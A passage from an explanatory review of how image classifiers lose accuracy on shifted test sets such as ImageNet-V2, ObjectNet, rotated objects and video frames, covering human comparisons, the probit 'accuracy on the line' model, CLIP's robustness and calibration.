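| | All, old | All, new | Objects only, old | Objects only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
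| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Shankar and colleagues found that every model they tested lost 5 to 8 points, while the five people lost about half a point on average. Person A was less accurate than FixRes on the old pictures but more accurate on the new ones, so the people's smaller drop is not just a result of their making few errors to begin with.

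The study has limits. All five participants also wrote the paper, and three had reviewed labels for the same pictures before. Those three then stayed away from the data for six months, and the two who had never seen the pictures did just as well. With 1,000 pictures per set, a difference of one or two points for one person could be chance, but chance would be unlikely to produce a difference of five. Anzaku and colleagues also note that it is unclear which of the three new test sets Shankar and colleagues drew their pictures from. If they had included many from TopImages, however, the models' accuracy should have dropped less than it did.

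Slight evidence suggests that the new pictures are harder for people too. The median time the five people spent on a picture was at most a minute for 756 of the old pictures and 714 of the new ones. Even on these pictures, FixRes's accuracy fell from 96.2% on the old set to 92.3% on the new one, while none of the five people lost more than one percentage point.

### How much of the drop is model failure

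These corrections can't be added together, because they overlap. A picture whose labelled object is small and stands behind two others will have several correct labels and will probably also get fewer votes from hurried workers. Subtracting 8 points for selection frequency and another 6 for multiple labels would count that picture twice, and the total would be larger than the accuracy drop itself.

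We can be fairly confident that classifiers had not merely memorised the quirks of the old test set. For pictures that people find as easy to confirm as the old ones, the best estimate of the loss in accuracy is 3.6 points instead of 11.7, and further bias in the voting could explain some of the 3.6 points.

Shankar and colleagues found that classifiers do fail on ordinary photographs that people can name. Roughly half of the drop was an effect of scoring and disappears when every correct label is accepted. The other half, some 5 to 8 points, consists of real errors on pictures that a trained person labels correctly about as often as those in the original set. These errors still count against the classifiers, even though the voting bias explains why the new set contains so many such pictures.

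Why these pictures are hard is the least understood part. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters such as sepia, but they did not test any of these. Selection frequency predicts the failures well, but it describes how people vote on a picture rather than any property of the scene, the light or the camera. So an engineer cannot set an acceptable range for it or measure it with a sensor on the road.

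## ObjectNet: photographing objects in varied poses and backgrounds

Recht and colleagues used existing photographs from Flickr, so they could only guess afterwards why some were hard to classify. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) chose in advance which properties of a scene should vary and paid people to take photographs that met these specifications. Each picture is labelled with the room, camera angle and object orientation that the researchers requested. Unlike selection frequency, these are physical properties, so a fall in accuracy when one of them changes has a physical cause.

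### Photographs taken to order

For ObjectNet, 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects in their own homes. A phone app offered each worker ten kinds of household object, described in a few words without example pictures, which might have steered workers towards typical specimens. It then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 orientations. An animation showed a box turning into position, with its faces labelled to match the object's, such as the front and top of a chair. The box stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object with it, holding or propping up the object if necessary. Workers came within about 20 degrees of the requested orientation.

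Photographers' bias also affects pose and setting. In photographs shared online, chairs mostly stand upright, face the camera and are in the usual rooms. ObjectNet assigns the room and pose at random, so a network can't rely on these patterns.

Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs and discarded about half. In 23% of cases the worker had photographed a picture of the object on a screen. The checkers rejected only clear violations, so pictures that were hard to recognise stayed in, whereas ImageNet's voting had tended to remove them. The finished set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It is for testing only, and its licence forbids using the pictures to adjust a model's weights.

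ObjectNet is in some respects easier than ImageNet, since most objects are near the centre and rarely blocked from view. It also leaves out anything alive, dangerous, fixed in place or too large to turn by hand. It contains no cars or pedestrians, so its error rates don't transfer directly to driving.

### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), on the 113 shared categories. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet, more than three times the drop on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the pictures correctly. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap did not noticeably narrow over those six years. Models trained on captioned web pictures have since narrowed it.

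To find the causes, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across the settings of each factor. The best and worst settings differed by 20 points for rotation and by 15 each for viewpoint and background. They report that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels with only the better settings.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ranked the settings from best to worst within each category before averaging over categories. A shared category has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. At 29% accuracy, the standard error for 41 pictures is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41), or about 7 points, and the gap between the best and worst of four equally hard groups is about twice that on average. Chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 15 points between rooms and about 10 between camera angles. The actual effect of chance is somewhat smaller because some categories are very easy or very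 hard, but it could still account for most of the gap between rooms. Keeping only the best settings raises the score partly for the same reason. Ranking the settings on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would avoid this problem.

The three gaps also can't be added together, because rotation and viewpoint overlap. A photo of an upright mug taken from above shows much the same side as a photo of a forward-tipped mug taken from the front. The ranking of rooms and angles differs by object category, so the figures don't identify a room or an angle that is hard in general.

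ObjectNet still has an advantage over ImageNet-V2, because anyone can use the recorded settings to reanalyse the pictures. But the phone, the lighting, the home and the particular mug or chair also change from picture to picture, so the total drop of 40 to 45 points combines their effects with those of the three controlled factors.

Barbu and colleagues tried to rule out the general look of the pictures as the cause of the drop in accuracy. As a one-time exception to their own licence, they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures. Accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per category, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On 11 other collections, 8 pictures per category had added about 37 points. The comparison is loose, since a network learning new categories has more to gain than one that already knows them. Still, if camera style or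 mismatched category names explained the whole drop, 64 pictures per category should have recovered more than about half of it. Retraining the last layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the test doesn't show how a network would do if its whole training had included varied poses.

### Cropping out the rest of the room

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had been tested on whole scenes. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures contain several, so a network can again be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared categories and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

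The gain in accuracy from cropping depends on the baseline. Compared with Barbu and colleagues' published scores, cropping recovered 10 to 15 points. Their code was not available, so Borji also ran his own code on the cropped and uncropped versions of each picture and found a gain of 20 to 30 points. His scores for the uncropped pictures were lower than theirs, which left more room for improvement. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)*, a 2019 paper on larger networks pretrained on more pictures, also reports a solid improvement from using Borji's boxes.

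Accuracy still drops substantially on any of these figures. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) assumes a gain of at most 30 points and estimates that a gap to ImageNet of at least 15 points remains. Subtracting the smaller gain from the published drop leaves 25 to 35 points. Borji and Barbu's team therefore agree that ObjectNet is much harder for these networks than ImageNet, but disagree about how much of the difference comes from recognising the object itself.

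Cropping removes clutter, but it also enlarges the object, because the program scales each crop to the network's input size. The networks had trained mostly on close-ups, so part of the gain may come from making the test pictures more like the training pictures. Borji checked this with ten categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. He trained one small network on whole pictures, one on pictures cropped to a box around the object, and one on objects cut out along their outlines, then tested each on the same kind of picture. They scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. Surroundings can therefore hurt even a network trained on pictures that include them, although the test had only 300 pictures and cropping to the box still enlarged the objects.

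The ObjectNet team's nearest thing to a reply is *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023). It used 2,500 pictures from each collection, covering 50 shared categories, and cropped both sets around the object. People recognised the objects equally well in the two sets, but networks were still less accurate on ObjectNet. If the networks received the same crops as the people, clutter can't explain the gap. The gap was widest for pictures that people needed longest to recognise, and CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, came closest to people.

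### Names, cameras and countries

Even with a tight crop, a network can score lower because ObjectNet and ImageNet use the same word differently. ObjectNet's workers saw only a short description, so someone asked for a "tray" might photograph something that ImageNet's labellers would have called something else. Borji found some plainly wrong labels, and groups of categories that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. CLIP avoids part of this problem because, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains, it compares a picture with written category names. A researcher can therefore give it ObjectNet's own names instead of translating them into ImageNet's, although CLIP can still match a name to the wrong kind of object.

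Poor picture quality may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. Borji noticed printers in dim light, a motion-blurred fan, shovels half covered by the hand holding them, and a pet food container that only its printed label identifies. ObjectNet doesn't record lighting, blur or occlusion, so the breakdown by room and pose can't show how much of the drop they cause.

Objects also differ from home to home. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. A human annotator marked an answer correct if any of the system's top five predictions matched the label. Accuracy was about 10 points lower in homes with incomes below $50 a month than in those with incomes above $3,500, and 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six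 systems labelled a picture of soap from Nepal as food.

Some of that difference comes from labelling by function, since the collection includes pots used for cooling under "refrigerators". DeVries and colleagues also compared extremes, so the effect on an average ObjectNet picture is probably smaller, though still large enough to matter. Barbu and colleagues randomised where a teapot stood and which way it faced, but each worker used whatever teapot was in the house. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that the set may not cover all the shapes and textures of an object.

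### Turning the same object

Computer graphics can isolate the effect of pose. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object without any background, first upright and then rotated, changing only the orientation. Twenty-four people, five image networks and seven vision-language models chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent for the people, the image networks and four of the seven vision-language models.

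| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

All five networks scored above 91% when the objects were turned by no more than 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain the loss in accuracy at other poses. The choice of pictures did exaggerate that loss, however. Ollikka and colleagues chose the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had failed on 45 of the 96 turned pictures but fails on only 14.5% of randomly turned objects. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on the others. Weighting these scores by EfficientNet's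 14.5% failure rate gives about 76%, which is a fairer estimate for a random pose and still more than 20 points below people's accuracy.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found the same weakness in CLIP, which stayed close to its ImageNet accuracy on nearly upright objects but did worse on rotated ones. Adding words such as "flipped" or "upside-down" to the written category descriptions helped. Both tests used the same object names, so confusion over names can't explain the difference.

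Some views don't show enough of an object for any observer to recognize it, such as a painting viewed from the edge, which hides the picture. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) calls such views accidental and distinguishes them from views that are merely uncommon, such as a cushion seen from an odd side. The features of nine widely used vision models were unstable in both cases. A safety engineer would need different remedies for the two, because a second camera or a brief movement can supply what an accidental view hides, while an uncommon view already contains information that the network fails to use.

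### How long people need

In a pilot by Barbu and colleagues, seven annotators identified objects in ObjectNet images with about 95% accuracy. They named the objects present in a scene, which is a more lenient task than giving the one name that matches the label. Most of the pictures they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of an object or views that hid its shape.

Mayo and colleagues showed online workers each cropped picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain, and asked them to choose among 50 names. In a smaller laboratory version, people given 10 seconds were nearly 100% accurate. People recognised slightly under 90% of the pictures after a brief flash. This share was about the same for ObjectNet as for ImageNet, so the poses and rooms that had greatly reduced the networks' accuracy hardly changed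 the difficulty for people.

Time matters more when objects are turned. The people tested by Ollikka and colleagues did about as badly as the networks at 40 milliseconds, and at 150 milliseconds they were still ten points below their best. *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation* (2016) also found that people take longer to categorise objects turned in depth, but cope more easily with changes of position. With no time limit, Ollikka's participants took two seconds on average, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres. Their 98.9% is therefore a fair standard for recognising what a picture contains, but it overstates what a driver would notice in time.

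The five networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but their errors overlapped much less with those people made at 40 milliseconds, so the similar scores do not mean that a network sees what a person sees at a glance. For example, all five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matches, while most people chose correctly even at 40 milliseconds.

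Specific physical properties also explain surprisingly little of what makes a picture hard for people. The pictures that people needed to view longest often had difficult lighting, hidden parts or blur. But Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing times for the ImageNet pictures and an existing set of 16 human-annotated properties, including pose and lighting. They describe the hard pictures as atypical in many different ways, so it would be difficult to list conditions for an engineer to check.

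### Multimodal models since 2024

The two Gemini models in the table come close to human accuracy, so not all neural networks are sensitive to pose. Newer models have since replaced all four in the table. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with healthy adults on 51 tests, many of them clinical. The models matched or beat people at naming plainly shown objects. But each model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average, the usual threshold for a clinical impairment, on 16 to 18 of the tests. They were especially weak at simple tasks such as comparing lines or separating overlapping shapes.

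Newer models still have trouble reasoning about rotation. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting whether an object had turned. On two tests of how far it had turned, they scored 37.1% and 39.2%, compared with 93.3% and 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. Closed models did better but showed the same pattern. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that current models can recognise an upside-down picture but often fail to predict from the upright version what it would look like when turned. Neither result shows that these models misname turned objects, since a model can recognise an overturned chair without judging its angle correctly.

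Training on several views of the same scene may remove much of the difficulty. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used sets of three pictures, two showing one object from different sides and the third showing a similar object, and tested whether people and networks could pick the odd one out. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, people averaged 78.9 and VGGT, a network trained to work out depth and camera position from several pictures, averaged 83.0, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, which VGGT uses as its first stage, scored only 28.5, but VGGT had an advantage over it because it processes two pictures together rather than separately. VGGT also matches shapes without naming them, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a classifier with ObjectNet's overturned chairs.

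## Comparing many models on old and new test sets

One classifier's loss of accuracy on a new test set does not show whether a better classifier would lose less. To find out, several research groups ran hundreds of models on the same pairs of test sets and plotted each model's accuracy on the new pictures against its accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures. The points lie almost exactly on a line for ImageNet-V2, the repeat of the original test set, and fairly close to one for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied poses.

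### The line for ImageNet-V2

Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the accuracies of their models, in percent:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

A model with 80% accuracy on the old test set should score 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 90% should score 79.7%. The slope of the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19. The ranking of the models hardly changed. PNASNet came first on the old set and third on the new one, and AlexNet came 64th on both.

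A straight line can't hold over the whole range, because it predicts a negative accuracy on the new test set for a model with 18% accuracy on the old one. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a probit scale, which stretches the two ends of the accuracy range. The probit of an accuracy is the *z* at which Φ(*z*), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% is close to 1 and 98% is close to 2, so the steps from 50% to 84% and from 84% to 98% are about the same size on this scale.

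A probit line drawn through just the scores of AlexNet and PNASNet is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = 0.94\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) - 0.305$$

The fit on the transformed scale comes within 0.3 points of the scores of VGG-19 and ResNet-152. For a model with 80% accuracy on the old test set, it gives 68.7% on the new one, practically the same as the straight line. At 90% it gives 81.6%, two points higher than the straight line. No model in 2019 reached 90%, so the choice of scale made little difference then. It matters for current models, which score 88 or 89% on the old set.

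### A model with difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues describe one way such a line could arise, but stress that it may not be the true explanation. Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill *s*, and a classifier labels a picture correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ). This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is one unit higher. Suppose also that the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ².

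The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(*s* − τ) over the pictures. Φ(*s* − τ) is the probability that a standard normal random number *Z* is at most *s* − τ, or equivalently that *Z* + τ is at most *s*. The sum of two independent normal numbers is also normal, here with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale the outer Φ disappears. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be one classifier's probit accuracies on the old and new sets. Solving the first for the skill gives *s* = μ₁ + *a*₁√(σ₁² + 1), and putting that into the second gives

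$$a_2 = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;a_1 + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

The classifier's skill cancels out, so every classifier lies on the same line. The slope depends only on how much image difficulty varies within each set, and the offset depends on how much harder the new images are on average. In this model, ImageNet-V2 images are harder on average than those in the old set, and their difficulty varies slightly more.

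The model assumes that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. A network trained on thousands of overturned chairs would classify them easily, and its accuracies would lie off the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, prove a related result that makes this condition explicit. They treat two categories as round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift changes the clouds' spread and moves their centres, partly in a random direction. The accuracies of linear classifiers then lie near a probit line, provided the random direction is independent of how the classifiers were built.

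The theory also implies that models should follow the line less closely if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The line explained 93% of the variation between models when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, and 44% when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel.

### Which methods moved models above the line

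Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the line as a baseline. In their example, one model scores 80% on the old set and 75% on the new one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on both, but it loses 14 points where the first loses only 5. To separate resistance to the shift from general accuracy, they define a model's effective robustness as

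$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f))$$

where β is the accuracy that the line through ordinary models gives for the new set. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Their collection of 204 ImageNet models included 86 designed or trained to be robust, for instance by training on distorted pictures or on pictures altered to mislead the network. These methods gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to digital corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated fog had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so good results on such corruptions are weak evidence of robustness on new, undistorted photographs.

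Some models trained on far more pictures were exceptions. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the line, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it. But a network trained on Google's collection of 300 million pictures was 0.2 points below it. More pictures alone don't seem to lift a model above the line. When Taori and colleagues randomly discarded up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training pictures, the models became less accurate but stayed on the line. Miller and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 when they varied training time, network size and the learning method. For 219 ImageNet models, their line explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

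Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. A model on the probit line that scores 80% on the old test set and 68.7% on the new one would drop to about 40% and 34.4% if it guessed at random on half of the pictures. The line predicts 29.4% on the new set for a model that scores 40% on the old one, so the model's effective robustness would rise by five points. Taori and colleagues therefore also require a method to raise accuracy on the new set.

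### CLIP and its training pictures

CLIP was the first model to score far above the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, without using ImageNet's labels. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2, where the probit line gives 64.3%. On ObjectNet it scored 72.3%. Copies of test pictures in the training data can't explain the ObjectNet result, because OpenAI collected that data before ObjectNet existed.

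Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a new last layer to the ImageNet training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. ImageNet-V2 accuracy rose to 75.9%, only half a point above the line, and ObjectNet accuracy fell to 66.2%. About two points of that fall came from no longer using ObjectNet's own category names. The researchers could not confidently explain the rest.

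CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained one network on the pictures and these texts using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with their usual category labels. Both stayed close to the usual line relating accuracy on the old and new test sets, so captions alone do not produce CLIP's robustness.

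They then turned to 15 million other Flickr pictures, on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures without any text. For the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained exactly one ImageNet category name, they used that name as the label, discarded the rest of the text and trained an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Changing the written category descriptions had no more effect than mixing in random guesses, and CLIP's type of training objective had little or no effect on ImageNet pictures.

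This is good evidence that the source of the pictures matters, and that language matters only because captions make it easy to assemble a varied collection. Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to greater diversity, but they compared whole collections and did not vary diversity by itself. ImageNet's voting removed photographs that puzzled the workers, and the lack of that filter in other collections may be enough to explain the benefit. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms CLIP's advantage on natural shifts but reports that CLIP generally did no better than comparable standard models on its other tests.

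### Where the line breaks or reverses

For some shifts, models' accuracies on the old and new test sets do not follow a linear trend. Miller and colleagues trained many networks to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

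The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data have lower accuracy on the new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong training labels combined with many nuisance features, which carry no information about the category, can be enough to cause this. They also proved that linear classifiers must have a large error on shifted data under such conditions. ImageNet also has wrong labels, but accuracies on its old and new test sets still follow a linear relation, so label errors alone don't break it.

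Two papers can report opposite trends in "effective robustness" for the same networks because they define the term differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines it as accuracy on the new test set divided by accuracy on the old one. In its experiments, this ratio rose as certain networks trained longer, while their distance from a fitted line, which is also called effective robustness, fell.

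### Scores of current models

*DINOv3* (2025) compares recent image models by training a linear classifier on each model's ImageNet features and testing it on the other sets. DINOv3, DINOv2 and Franca learned from images alone, and the other three learned from captioned images. The fourth column gives the ImageNet-V2 score predicted by the probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet. All figures are percentages.

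| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Expected from the line | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 66.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 71.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 78.6 |
| PE-core | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 80.2 |

On ImageNet-V2, the accuracy of these models is still within two points of a line drawn through networks from 2012 and 2018. They lose 7 to 10 points relative to the original test set, compared with 11 to 14 for models from 2019, mostly because they are more accurate on the original test set and the line predicts smaller losses at higher accuracy. Some of the remaining errors are due to wrong labels. By one count, about 12% of the ImageNet-V2 labels are wrong, and DINOv3's predictions differ from fewer than 19% of all the labels, so this test set has little room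 left to show progress.

The models differ by less than 5 points on ImageNet but by almost 26 on ObjectNet. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 12.6 on ObjectNet. ResNet-152 had earlier scored 29% on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet column covers only the 113 categories shared with ImageNet, so the difference between the two columns is not the true drop in accuracy. DINOv3's result also fits the finding of Fang and colleagues that robustness does not require captions.

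*AdaLoop* (2026) tested leading general-purpose models of late 2026 on 24 visual puzzle tasks, such as matching shapes and completing jigsaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard version of the tasks and 80.6% on a shifted version. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of the three had trained on the standard version for this test, so the shifted puzzles may just be harder. The scores are weak evidence about naming objects in photographs.

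### Confidence on shifted pictures

A system that acts only on confident predictions also needs its confidence to be accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the pictures for which it reports 80% confidence. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet the average gap was 9.4 percentage points for ConvNeXt and 3.8 for an older vision transformer, although ConvNeXt was more accurate. The older networks tended to be overconfident, while ConvNeXt and two other newer networks were underconfident.

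On ImageNet-V2, the gap shrank by 2 to 4 points for the newer networks and grew by 2 to 5 for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which offsets a network's initial underconfidence. The improvement therefore comes from two errors cancelling, and correcting only one of them can undo it. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all of a network's scores by one number, cut ConvNeXt's gap on ImageNet from 9.4 points to 1.6. But on heavily corrupted pictures, it left EVA, another new network, with a gap up to 3.4 points larger than with no correction.

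### Whether the old tests have become familiar

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, question whether high scores on the older shifted sets show robustness. Networks trained only on ImageNet had rarely seen heavy blur, noise or compression damage, but web collections contain many such pictures. A model trained on them may do well because it has already seen similar images. Li and colleagues therefore designed six replacement distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from hundreds of small unrelated pictures.

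They support the claim by finding web pictures that resemble the old corruptions. Their own distortions are also further from web data on a standard measure of distance between picture collections, at about 70 against 40 for the old corruptions. They also point out that models score lower on the new distortions, but this is weaker evidence, because a mosaic destroys edges and textures and so would be hard even for a model that had seen many mosaics. Still, it is hard to explain by familiarity alone why the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to view each picture.

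The argument is strongest for artificial corruptions and drawing styles, which Li and colleagues discuss directly. It applies less directly to ObjectNet, because CLIP can't have been trained on those photographs. But its training data probably includes many chairs lying on their sides, and the experiments of Fang and colleagues suggest that this kind of exposure produces the gain. If a model copes with a condition, it doesn't matter for a product whether the model generalises well or was trained on similar images. The distinction matters for conditions that are rare on the web, such as the view from a bumper-mounted camera in a tunnel, because a high ObjectNet score is little evidence that the model will cope with them.

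### A single model in a product

If models' scores on the old and new test sets fall close to a line, a buyer can use ImageNet scores to choose between two classifiers, since the one with the higher score will probably also do better on similar new photographs. The line doesn't show that the chosen classifier is good enough, or that improving it on the old test will improve it on the new one. When CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, its ObjectNet accuracy fell.

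Each point on the plot is also an average over up to 1,000 categories, and two models at the same point can fail on different pictures. ImageNet-V2 has ten pictures per category, so if a model's accuracy on school buses is 70%, the standard error is about 14 points. A maker of driver-assistance systems would learn almost nothing about school buses from that estimate.

The line also applies only to one pair of test sets. Even the three sets that Recht and colleagues drew from the same Flickr candidates each have a different line. A manufacturer can find the line for its own cameras and streets only by collecting and labelling pictures from them, and it can use those pictures to measure its model directly.

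## Consecutive video frames and object detectors

When a car manufacturer films streets from a moving car, consecutive frames are almost identical. The movement of the car and its surroundings shifts the image slightly between frames, so no artificial shifts are needed. Two research teams have used ordinary video to test whether a classifier that is right on one frame is also right on the frames next to it. Others have tested object detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle needs because they draw a box around each object as well as name it.

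### Frames up to a third of a second apart

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, sampled 56,209 frames from YouTube clips, each from a different shot of a single object. They also took the five frames before and the five frames after each of these anchor frames, at 15 frames a second. They trained each of 12 network designs twice, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights, and counted how often a network that labelled the anchor correctly also labelled a neighbouring frame correctly. The best networks lost only about 3% on frames 0.3 seconds from the anchor.

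Nobody had checked the neighbouring frames, and a dog can turn its head away in a third of a second. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) therefore had four trained reviewers compare each anchor with up to ten frames on either side. The reviewers saw one pair at a time, because people easily overlook changes in a longer sequence. They rejected a neighbour if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature was visible in only one of the two frames. All four then discussed the doubtful pairs and kept a neighbour only if a strict majority found it similar. They kept about 81% of the pairs. They also corrected the labels of 834 YouTube anchors, 41% of those they kept.

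The result was two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust with 1,109 anchors and YTBB-Robust with 2,030. Shankar and colleagues scored each network on the anchors and then on the worst frame in each group. The second score is worst-case accuracy, measured over neighbouring frames instead of shifts. The table gives their results in percent for two networks, and later figures for CLIP from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

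| Classifier | Test set | Anchor frame | Worst nearby frame | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet training only | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet training only | YTBB-Robust | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames | YTBB-Robust | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |
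| CLIP | YTBB-Robust | 95.2 | 88.5 | 6.7 |

These losses are much larger than the 3% that Gu and colleagues found, mainly because a single misclassified frame among about 20 makes the whole group count as an error. Training on video frames made ResNet-152 far more accurate but barely reduced its loss on the first set. CLIP, from 2021, roughly halved that loss. An EfficientNet from the same period did equally well, losing 5.9 points on the first set and 4.2 on the second, so a model can reach losses this low without using captions as CLIP does.

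### Blur, compression and pose

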